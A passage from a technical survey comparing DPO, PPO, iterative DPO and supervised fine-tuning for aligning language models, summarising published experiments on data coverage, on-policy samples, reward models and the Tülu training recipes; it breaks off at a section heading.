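Adding the experts' demonstrations made a large difference. The leaders of the three teams of scholars judged answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the new model to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements, against 14.4% the other way. Adding the pairs as well changed much less, and the three judges disagreed about it:

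| Judge | Demonstrations only better (%) | Demonstrations and pairs better (%) | Tie (%) | Both fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of team 1 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 29.3 |
| Leader of team 2 | 24.0 | 37.3 | 38.0 | 0.7 |
| Leader of team 3 | 28.0 | 36.7 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| All judgements | 20.9 | 28.0 | 36.4 | 14.7 |

The overall difference was not significant when each prompt was decided by majority verdict (p = .166). The leader of team 2 found a significant advantage for the model trained on the pairs, largely because of the prompts written by team 3, where this judge preferred that model 46% of the time and the other model 10% of the time. The leader of team 1 saw practically no difference. The judges' agreement on individual prompts was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.036, where 1 means perfect agreement.

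These results are compatible with delta learning. Geng and colleagues found that SFT greatly reduced performance when the demonstrations were weak, but here the experts' demonstrations were clearly better than the model's own answers. The model could learn most of what the experts wanted from SFT, so the rejected answers had less to add.

### How much supervised training DPO needs first

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO on Mistral 7B with and without SFT first. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations out of 10, the model scored 6.75 when DPO followed SFT and 4.92 when DPO was applied directly to the base model. With CPO, a related method whose loss includes SFT on the chosen answers, skipping the separate SFT stage lowered the score only from 6.40 to 6.06. A plausible reason is that DPO rewards only the margin between two answers, and a base model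 can widen that margin without learning to write either kind of answer reliably.

The result was different on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. DPO scored 63.1 when applied directly to the base model and 59.9 after SFT, while SFT alone scored 60.9. SFT evidently mattered more for holding a conversation than for answering multiple-choice questions. The SFT data came from UltraChat and the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, so skipping SFT also meant leaving out the UltraChat data, and the study can't separate the two effects.

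A fairly small supervised stage may be enough. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 examples, then applied eight different preference losses to each resulting model. Models that started from 5 to 10% of the examples, roughly 10,000 to 21,000, reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score of those that started from the full set. AlpacaFarm's supervised gains also came almost entirely from its first 10,000 demonstrations. Both results concern general instructions, and a model that must learn new knowledge or skills from its demonstrations could need far more.

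### Comparing two answers or scoring each one

Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same eight losses to find out which part of a preference loss matters. Four of the losses, including DPO and ORPO, are pairwise: they depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, and push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. They tuned every method over a shared range of settings, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

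Llama 3.1 8B scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on ArenaHard when trained with pairwise losses, and between 13.5 and 17.3 with pointwise losses. If the grouping made no difference, the probability that every pairwise loss would outscore every pointwise loss would be 1 in 70. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B. Whether a method scored an answer by its odds or by its ratio to the reference model had no consistent effect. Li tested 20 DPO variants and likewise found none that reliably beat the original.

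The difference between the two groups mattered less at other levels of difficulty. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they were hard to tell apart on general instructions, and all eight methods won between 87% and 93% of comparisons on Reddit summaries. The SFT model won 36% of the summary comparisons, and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model scored 2.6 on ArenaHard, so any of these methods was a large improvement on stopping after SFT.

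Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. These losses keep adjusting the scores of both answers even when the model already ranks the pair correctly, whereas a pairwise loss can concentrate on pairs the model still gets wrong. But a pairwise loss also stays the same when both scores fall together, so the chosen answer can lose probability. Cal-DPO, one of the pointwise methods, adds terms designed to prevent that fall, and it scored 15.2 on ArenaHard against 19.0 for DPO. Keeping the chosen answers from losing probability therefore likely did not improve the model's own answers to ordinary instructions.

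## What a reward model and fresh samples add: DPO against PPO

PPO did better than DPO on dialogue, safety and programming in the broadest early comparison of the two. Later experiments kept the loss the same and changed only the training answers. DPO improved a great deal when the model trained on its own recent answers, so fresh samples probably account for much of PPO's advantage. Most of these experiments still needed a reward model, because people cannot label new answers throughout a training run.

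### Answers that appear in no pair

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the early comparison. They also proved that every model an ideal PPO run can produce minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minima that PPO cannot reach.

The first half follows because DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta\Delta_\theta(y)$ as the score, and both losses have the same minimum. If a reward model reaches this minimum and PPO finds the ideal language model for it, the language model's $\beta\Delta_\theta(y)$ equals the reward plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels within a pair, so the language model also minimises the DPO loss.

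Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and one preference pair, in which answer 1 is preferred to answer 2.

| Probability of | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained model gives answer 1 the probability $a$ and answer 2 the probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. It reaches its lowest value, zero, whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A model can therefore put 0.9 on answer 3, which appears nowhere in the data, and still have zero loss. PPO's ideal solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training.

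The example depends on the reference model giving answer 3 a probability of exactly zero, but language models normally give every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Suppose the reference model gave answer 3 a probability of 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that scored answer 3 just 0.84 above answer 1 would lead an ideal PPO run to the same 9:1 odds in favour of answer 3. Training the reward model on the single pair would not rule out this mistake, because the pair contains no information about answer 3.

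The proof also assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) adds that the example needs a judge who always prefers answer 1, which the Bradley-Terry model allows only if rewards are unbounded. It also notes that the example lets DPO make arbitrarily large errors about unseen answers. The paper relaxes these assumptions and still finds that DPO can fail when the data cover too few of the possible answers.

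The theorem is thus compatible with the proof by Swamy and colleagues that RLHF and DPO share a solution under ideal conditions. It matters in practice because of what happens during training. Shifting probability to answer 3 does not change the DPO loss. After such a shift in a PPO run, the model soon samples answer 3, so the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. This gives PPO a chance to correct the shift, though it can still fail if the reward model overrates the answer.

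Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, where the preference pairs covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

### Training a model to be safe

The first large experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues chose the more helpful answer when both answers in a pair were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on the Alpaca data. They evaluated the results with the dataset's official scoring models, which were not used in training.

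The team also tested repeated DPO, often called iterative DPO. In each round, the current model writes new answers, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The trained model then becomes the reference model for the next round. Like PPO, repeated DPO therefore uses a reward model and fresh answers, although it refreshes the answers less often than PPO does.

| Training | Extra SFT on safe answers first | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
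|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | no | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | no | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO | yes | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Repeated DPO, one round | yes | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Repeated DPO, four rounds | yes | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | no | 99.5 | +1.69 |
| PPO | yes | 99.6 | +4.47 |

Helpfulness is a reward-model score relative to Beaver, the model that the dataset's creators released.

DPO did poorly when it started from the Alpaca model, probably because the stored answers were unlike those the model would write. SFT on the dataset's safe answers brought the model closer to the data and raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Replacing the stored answers with the model's own raised the safety rate by another 15 points in one round, and a second round brought it to 99.7%. PPO reached 99.5% without such preparation.

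Repeated DPO matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful. The usual comparison of 99.9% with 99.5% understates this difference, because only the repeated DPO runs had the extra SFT. With the same starting model, PPO's helpfulness score was 7.4 points higher. A reward model and new samples can't fully explain that gap, since both methods used them. PPO generated new answers continually during five passes over the prompts, while repeated DPO collected them in rounds, and the two methods used different losses. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

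DPO's results also depended heavily on which pairs it was trained on. Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised its safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% and its helpfulness to +2.46. Also removing the pairs in which both answers were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86. The paper reports this last run as the DPO result in its main benchmark.

PPO was sensitive to the same filtering, though its safety rate stayed above 92%. With both kinds of pairs removed, its helpfulness fell to −8.04 and the model often refused to answer. The remaining pairs trained the reward model only on safety, and a refusal is always safe. PPO's fresh samples could not supply the information missing from the labels.

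### Dialogue

For general dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the SFT model at 0.532, DPO at 0.611, repeated DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. By this measure, repeated DPO closed more than half the gap between DPO and PPO.

GPT-4 and human judges also compared the answers directly. The table gives the outcomes in percent.

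| Comparison | Judge | PPO better | Tie | DPO version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO and DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO and repeated DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| PPO and repeated DPO | People | 38 | 29 | 33 |

GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30, ties excluded, would occur about one time in five. The human result is in the same direction and somewhat stronger, but GPT-4 agreed with the human judgements only about 60% of the time. The evidence favours PPO over ordinary DPO on dialogue, but PPO's lead over repeated DPO is uncertain.

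Both methods did worse when the team trained on only the "helpful-base" part of HH-RLHF. PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602, and DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544, barely above the SFT model. PPO's new answers evidently did not make up for the less varied human judgements, because the reward model had to learn from the same narrow set.

### Competitive programming

The largest differences were in programming. APPS is a collection of problems with test cases, and the table gives the share of its introductory problems that each model solved with at least one of five programs.

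| Code Llama model | SFT (%) | Repeated DPO (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

Every model did worse after repeated DPO than after SFT. PPO didn't improve the smallest model, but it added 2.7 points at 13 billion parameters and 5.8 points at 34 billion. The largest model also improved on harder problems, from 10.1% to 18.0% at the interview level and from 3.9% to 9.1% at the competition level. Larger models probably gained more because they write correct programs more often, which gives PPO more to reinforce.

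The results were more extreme on CodeContests, a harder benchmark. Each 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, checked them on the public tests, and could submit ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, repeated DPO 3.2%, and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code.

These experiments are less well matched than the dialogue experiment, and we can learn little from them about learned reward models because the reward came directly from test cases. A program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For repeated DPO on APPS, the base model generated five programs per problem, and the team used the tests to label them. When all five failed, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. Many pairs therefore probably combined the model's own code with code from another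 source.

PPO also trained for longer, making 16 passes over the problems and writing new programs each time. The team kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. DPO made one pass, because DPO training had made the code worse. Stopping early was reasonable, but it gave PPO far more chances to find and reinforce a correct solution. The result is good evidence that this DPO recipe was unsuitable for hard programming problems, but weaker evidence about what DPO could do with the same number of fresh, correctly labelled programs.

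### How much PPO's own settings mattered

Before comparing the methods, Xu and colleagues spent considerable effort on improving PPO. They added three changes one after another to a basic version with batches of 64 answers:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard mean and spread, so the size of an update depends less on the scale of the rewards.
- Larger batches, 512 answers by default, make each update less dependent on a few lucky or unlucky samples.
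- A moving reference model slowly follows the model in training, so the KL penalty does not hold it close to the original SFT model throughout.

| Version at 34 billion parameters (7 billion for dialogue) | Introductory APPS (%) | Competition APPS (%) | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 3.9 | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 1.1 | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 4.6 | 0.716 |
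| With larger batches as well | 42.3 | 7.5 | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4 | 9.1 | 0.718 |

Basic PPO did far worse than both SFT and repeated DPO, solving fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. With all three changes, it beat both. A paper that reports a weak PPO baseline without describing the tuning is therefore poor evidence against PPO, at least on difficult tasks. The weak PPO result of Sharma and colleagues is open to this doubt.

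In the dialogue column, even basic PPO scored 0.706, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for repeated DPO. Poor tuning can't explain every case in which PPO loses to DPO. Small batches are probably especially noisy for code, because rewards are either 0 or 10 and correct programs are rare.

The moving reference model also complicates the comparison with DPO, because PPO's penalty no longer measures the distance from the original SFT model. The tuned version of PPO therefore does not optimize exactly the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Repeated DPO makes a similar change by replacing the reference model after each round.

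### Keeping the loss and changing the samples

Xu and colleagues compared whole recipes that differed in loss, samples and amount of training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed only the samples. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the margin between two answers towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow without limit.

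The experiment was artificial, and the true preferences were known because a "gold" preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It relabelled four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter T5 model was trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the on-policy runs, a second model of that size was first trained to predict the gold labels, then used to evaluate new answers from the model in training. The gold model evaluated the finished models.

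This design gave the offline runs better labels, since the second preference model made mistakes. The team also tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs, but used one fixed configuration for on-policy training. On-policy training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, with the widest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. It also generally did better at a given KL divergence from the SFT model, though both kinds of training eventually over-optimised.

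Swamy and colleagues found a similar gap with DPO itself. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. DPO on newly sampled pairs had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher than DPO on the stored pairs, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the amount of preference data.

The new summaries in that experiment were "fresh" only in a limited sense, because the starting model wrote them all in one batch before the DPO run began. The gain came from using these summaries instead of ones by various other models, and the reward model's labels instead of the stored ones.

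A variation on the experiment supports this reading. The team built a new dataset in which the SFT model wrote both answers in every pair and GPT-4o labelled them. A round of DPO on newly sampled pairs from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO, since both methods trained on the same kind of answer. But a further round, on samples from the model already trained with DPO, still improved results, because the stored answers no longer matched what the model wrote after DPO.

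### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this ageing more directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how many update steps passed before the program generating answers received the latest version of the model. In the offline run, the program never received a new version, so all the answers came from the starting model.

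For general instructions, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene, scored the answers, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For mathematics, a program checked whether the final answer was correct. The team trained separate models for the two tasks. The offline runs used the same scoring and also began with the model's own answers, so the main difference was the age of the samples. GPT-4o judged the answers on the two instruction benchmarks in the table.

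| Training | New version of the model generates answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | ArenaHard (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| DPO | never | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO | every 100 steps | not tested | not tested | 58.9 |
| DPO | every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO | every 5 steps | 58.5 | 49.8 | not tested |
| DPO | every step | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
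| GRPO | every step | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Updating the samples raised DPO's AlpacaEval score by more than 20 points over the offline run and its mathematics score by about 5. The samples could come from an earlier version of the model. A delay of 100 steps did no harm in mathematics, and a delay of 10 steps did little or no harm on AlpacaEval. The ArenaHard score looks weaker with a 10-step delay, but an older GPT-4 judge rated that model about the same as the one whose sample source was updated at every step. Tang and colleagues also found that small departures from the on-policy order did not affect performance, but larger ones reduced it.

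With fresh samples, DPO and GRPO gave similar results. The experiment did not include PPO, but GRPO is closely related to it. The learning rule seems to have mattered much less here than the use of fresh samples, unlike in the programming experiment of Xu and colleagues.

The large gains on instructions should be read with some caution, because the reward model favoured long answers and the models learned to write longer ones as training went on. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval makes its own correction for length, which should reduce the problem but not remove it entirely. Fresh samples made DPO better at raising this particular reward, including in ways that damaged mathematical skill. The model trained with fresh samples on instructions fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH500.

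DPO training was also often unstable in these experiments. Some runs suddenly diverged, and the team reduced the problem by changing an optimiser setting. On instructions, a delay of 100 steps was too unstable to use with the chosen settings. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* warns, however, that using too much on-policy data can also destabilise DPO and sharply reduce performance.

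Fresh samples may also be more useful at some stages of training than at others. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that DPO needs different kinds of answers as training proceeds. Some recipes start with other models' answers and use the model's own later, which makes sense if the starting model rarely writes a good answer.

### Does the gap come from coverage?

One explanation for these results is that stored pairs leave too many possible answers uncovered. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argued early on that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the most capable models. Song and colleagues made the idea precise for the case where the reference model writes the answers in the dataset. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that

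$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt, every answer and every possible language model $\pi$. In other words, the reference model must give a reasonable probability to anything the trained model might write. The weaker condition, local coverage, requires this only for language models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee the best solution, whereas RLHF needs only local coverage. This is because RLHF calculates its KL penalty on answers from the model being trained, which can keep that model within the covered region. DPO's loss uses only stored answers, so the trained model can end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

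Suppose training raises the probability of a strange answer from one in a million under the reference model to 0.9. The KL divergence for that prompt is then at least 12.1, which gives a KL penalty of at least 1.2 units of reward when $\beta = 0.1$. RLHF will make this change only if the reward model overrates the answer by enough to outweigh the penalty. DPO can make the same change without increasing its loss if the answer appears in no preference pair.

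The theory led to a hybrid method, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh, unlabelled samples. HyPO beat DPO on Reddit summaries and general chat benchmarks, and on the summaries it also stayed closer to the reference model. This is good evidence that DPO is weaker partly because it lacks control over unseen answers. That can't be the only reason, because Swamy and colleagues note that adding the penalty did not bring DPO fully up to the level of online methods. In their own comparison, the gap remained even though they used the same form of regularisation with stored and fresh pairs.

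Tang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the coverage explanation. They saved every pair from an on-policy run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them. The new model saw the same answers and labels as the on-policy one, but not at the point in training when it would have written those answers itself. On most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training, and it came close to the on-policy result only on general chat. A wide range of answers was therefore not enough, because the answers also had to be relevant to the current model when it trained on them.

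The order of the data mattered less under other conditions. With SFT on the better answer of each pair instead of IPO, the shuffled data worked about as well as on-policy training. On two of the three datasets, the shuffled data also came closer to the on-policy result as the model grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Coverage may explain more of the gap for large models, though ordinary offline training caught up much more slowly.

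The quality of the stored answers does not explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues had the best on-policy model write both answers in every pair, but training the SFT model offline on these pairs barely improved it. The dataset was full of good answers but lacked answers that the SFT model was likely to write, so its problem was not the lack of good answers that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as the coverage problem. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, even though their average quality was lower. Geng and colleagues saw a related failure when both answers in their pairs came from models much stronger than the student.

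### Easier to judge than to write

Swamy and colleagues propose a different explanation. Judging a summary may be simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and the later training stage then searches for a language model that does well under that rule. DPO has to learn how to write summaries directly from the same pairs, which is harder.

Several results fit this account. Reward models that give the whole answer a single score predicted held-out preferences better than DPO-trained models of the same size, which score an answer through the probabilities of its tokens. The reward models also chose better summaries in best-of-n sampling. A reward model much smaller than the language model worked nearly as well as one of equal size, as we would expect if the rule for judging summaries is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues also used extra prompts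 to nearly triple the number of newly sampled pairs, but this made almost no difference. It should have helped if the benefit came merely from having more examples to guide the search.

They then looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In the first, the model had to summarise each post in two words. Another round of DPO on fresh samples improved the win rate by only about one point. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one human-written summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. Fresh samples gave no gain, although further offline training raised the score slightly.

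The two-word test doesn't distinguish this explanation from coverage. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than full ones, so the stored pairs cover a larger share of them. The ROUGE-L test avoids that problem because its summaries have their normal length, but its result could also mean that the reward model was too inaccurate to help. That would agree with the broader claim that fresh samples are useful only when a reward model can learn to judge them, but it wouldn't show that the relative difficulty of writing and judging is what matters.

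Tang and colleagues' findings on accuracy fit this explanation if we distinguish the accuracy of a separate preference model from that of the language model being trained. Their preference models also ranked answers more accurately than the trained language models did. But language models that ranked stored pairs more accurately did not write better answers. On-policy models wrote the best answers and ranked the stored pairs correctly less than half the time. An accurate preference model is useful for labelling new samples, but training the language model to rank old ones more accurately evidently does not have the same effect.

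*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical case in which a reward model needs less data than DPO. The true reward depends on only $k$ of an answer's $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model that looks for such a sparse rule can have an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 92, roughly a hundredth of $d$. DPO lacks this advantage because it expresses the reward through the language model's probabilities, which hides the reward's simple structure. The proof uses linear models and a method designed to find sparse rules, so the hundredfold difference may not hold for large neural networks.

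The same analysis shows that a separate reward model can help or do harm. With unlimited data, RLHF is at least as good as DPO if the reward model can express the true preferences but the language model cannot represent the ideal distribution of answers. Even DPO with fresh samples may not catch up in that case. If the reward model is the weaker of the two, DPO is at least as good as RLHF, because RLHF loses information when it compresses the preferences into scores. As an example of such a difference in capacity, Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model.

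## DPO and PPO in the open Tülu and Olmo recipes

Tülu and Olmo are open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. The institute publishes its training data, code and intermediate models, so we can follow its choice between DPO and PPO from one release to the next. In the first comparison, in 2024, PPO did slightly better than DPO when both were trained on the same preference pairs. By November of that year PPO no longer did better, and the Tülu team chose DPO because it needed less compute. Reinforcement learning stayed in the recipe as a later stage, mostly with rewards from automatic checks.

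### PPO against DPO on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with both DPO and PPO on five preference datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, StackExchange, Chatbot Arena and Nectar. StackExchange contains pairs of forum answers ranked by users' votes. Chatbot Arena contains votes from volunteers who compared two chatbots. Nectar's answers and labels come from language models. The team cut every dataset to 60,908 pairs except Chatbot Arena, which had only 20,465. PPO's reward model also had 13 billion parameters.

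The evaluation used 11 benchmarks covering six skills, and the overall average weights each skill equally. Training on UltraFeedback raised the average from 56.8 for the SFT model to 61.0 with DPO and 62.2 with PPO. DPO achieved nearly four fifths of PPO's gain. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's for each dataset.

| Preference data | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
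|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

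PPO had a higher average than DPO with each of the five datasets. Its mean lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant at the 5% level but far smaller than the gaps Xu and colleagues found in programming.

Some of the average differences for individual skills come mostly from one dataset. PPO led by 2.3 points in safety on average, but without Chatbot Arena it was 0.2 points behind on average across the other four datasets. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's lead in reasoning and most of its deficit in truthfulness. With UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO was ahead on truthfulness. Only the coding result was consistent, with PPO ahead on all five datasets.

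Even in coding, much of PPO's lead came from DPO scoring below the SFT model. The SFT model scored 45.1, while DPO averaged 43.5 over the five datasets and PPO averaged 46.4. Training on Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO. PPO also produced smaller improvements in some cases. On Nectar, DPO raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 68.1, while PPO raised it only to 60.1. These results suggest that PPO sometimes changed the model less than DPO did. This is plausible because DPO used a smaller $\beta$ and made more passes over the data. The UltraFeedback results don't fit this explanation, because PPO gained more than DPO on every skill except safety.

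The near-zero difference in instruction following also comes from two opposite effects that nearly cancel. The score averages two versions of AlpacaEval and IFEval, which uses a program to check explicit requirements such as a minimum number of words. PPO scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the first version. For the average difference to be +0.1, PPO must have scored about 3 points or more below DPO on IFEval.

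PPO-trained models were also far more likely to work through mathematics and reasoning problems step by step, even without a worked example in the prompt. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gains in reasoning.

### The choice of data mattered more

The same team trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Its average score ranged from 51.5 with a 2024 Chatbot Arena dataset to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The two Chatbot Arena datasets scored low because they made the model much less safe. Without those two, the range is still 4.8 points, about seven times PPO's mean lead over DPO.

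Dataset size did not explain the differences. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, averaged 58.0, and HH-RLHF, with 158,530, averaged 58.1. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both have separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. When the team chose the better answer in each UltraFeedback pair by averaging those ratings, DPO reached 61.0, compared with 60.3 when the team used the dataset's single overall rating. This 0.7-point difference is as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

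The quality of the answers had little effect on DPO's scores. The team built sets of 10,000 pairs from the strongest, middle and weakest groups of models in UltraFeedback, and DPO scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. This agrees with the delta learning results, where the contrast between two answers mattered more than the quality of either one.

No dataset improved factual knowledge much. All 14 DPO models scored within a point of the SFT model's 55.4 there, while the best ones gained more than 8 points in truthfulness and instruction following.

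### Larger reward models and better-aimed prompts

Ivison and colleagues also tried to improve the two ingredients that only PPO uses, its reward model and its unlabelled prompts. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. They then tested each reward model in three ways:

- on RewardBench, which checks whether the better of two answers gets the higher score
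- in best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model
- in PPO on the UltraFeedback prompts

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO (%) | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
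| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 53 to 58. It made little difference elsewhere, and the overall average rose by only 0.6 points. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the PPO model with the lowest average score, so a developer can't safely choose a reward model by that benchmark alone.

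When the larger reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, 67% of the chosen GSM8K answers were correct, compared with 58% of the PPO-trained model's single answers. PPO evidently didn't fully turn the reward model's ability to identify correct solutions into an ability to write them. On AlpacaEval 2, the PPO-trained model did better, scoring 26.7% against 22.4% for best-of-16.

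PPO also worked with a weaker KL penalty when the reward model was larger. The team used $\beta = 0.0325$ with the 70-billion-parameter reward models and 0.05 with the smaller ones, whose results dropped sharply at low values. This fits the usual account of over-optimisation, since a more accurate reward model has fewer errors to exploit. The 0.6-point gain therefore reflects both a larger reward model and a weaker penalty. In this version, PPO beat DPO by 1.8 points in total. Both methods used the same labels, but PPO had the help of a model five times as large.

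The choice of prompts made a large difference in a narrow case. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the GSM8K score from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. DPO would have needed labelled pairs of answers to use those prompts. With weaker reward models, PPO often did not benefit from mathematics prompts that differed from the reward models' training data. With the smallest reward model, it did worse using those prompts than using ordinary UltraFeedback prompts.

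Changing the prompts did not improve a general-purpose model overall. The team replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding requests, keeping the total at 60,908. With the best reward model, coding rose from 47.3 to 48.4, but GSM8K fell from 58.0 to 56.5 and the overall average from 62.8 to 62.4. UltraFeedback already covers a wide range of requests, so the new prompts probably added little.

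### Longer training and a newer base model

Ivison and colleagues also let their best PPO run continue for three passes over the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout, but IFEval peaked after about half a pass and GSM8K after one. Using AlpacaEval 2 alone to decide when to stop would have meant training at least three times as long as was best for GSM8K. AlpacaEval is the benchmark closest to what the reward model learned, because GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback data and also judges AlpacaEval.

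The team repeated the main comparison on Llama 3 8B with the settings it had used for the older model. The SFT model averaged 61.3, the DPO model 64.1, and the PPO model 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. One sentence in the paper ranks DPO above PPO, but the published scores are higher for PPO.

PPO again led DPO by about a point overall, but its lead came from different skills than with the other base model. With the smaller reward model, PPO was 5.6 points ahead on instruction following and slightly behind on the other five skills taken together. Its coding lead was only 0.3 points. In the same experiment, adding mathematics and coding prompts cut the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

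### Why Tülu 3 chose DPO

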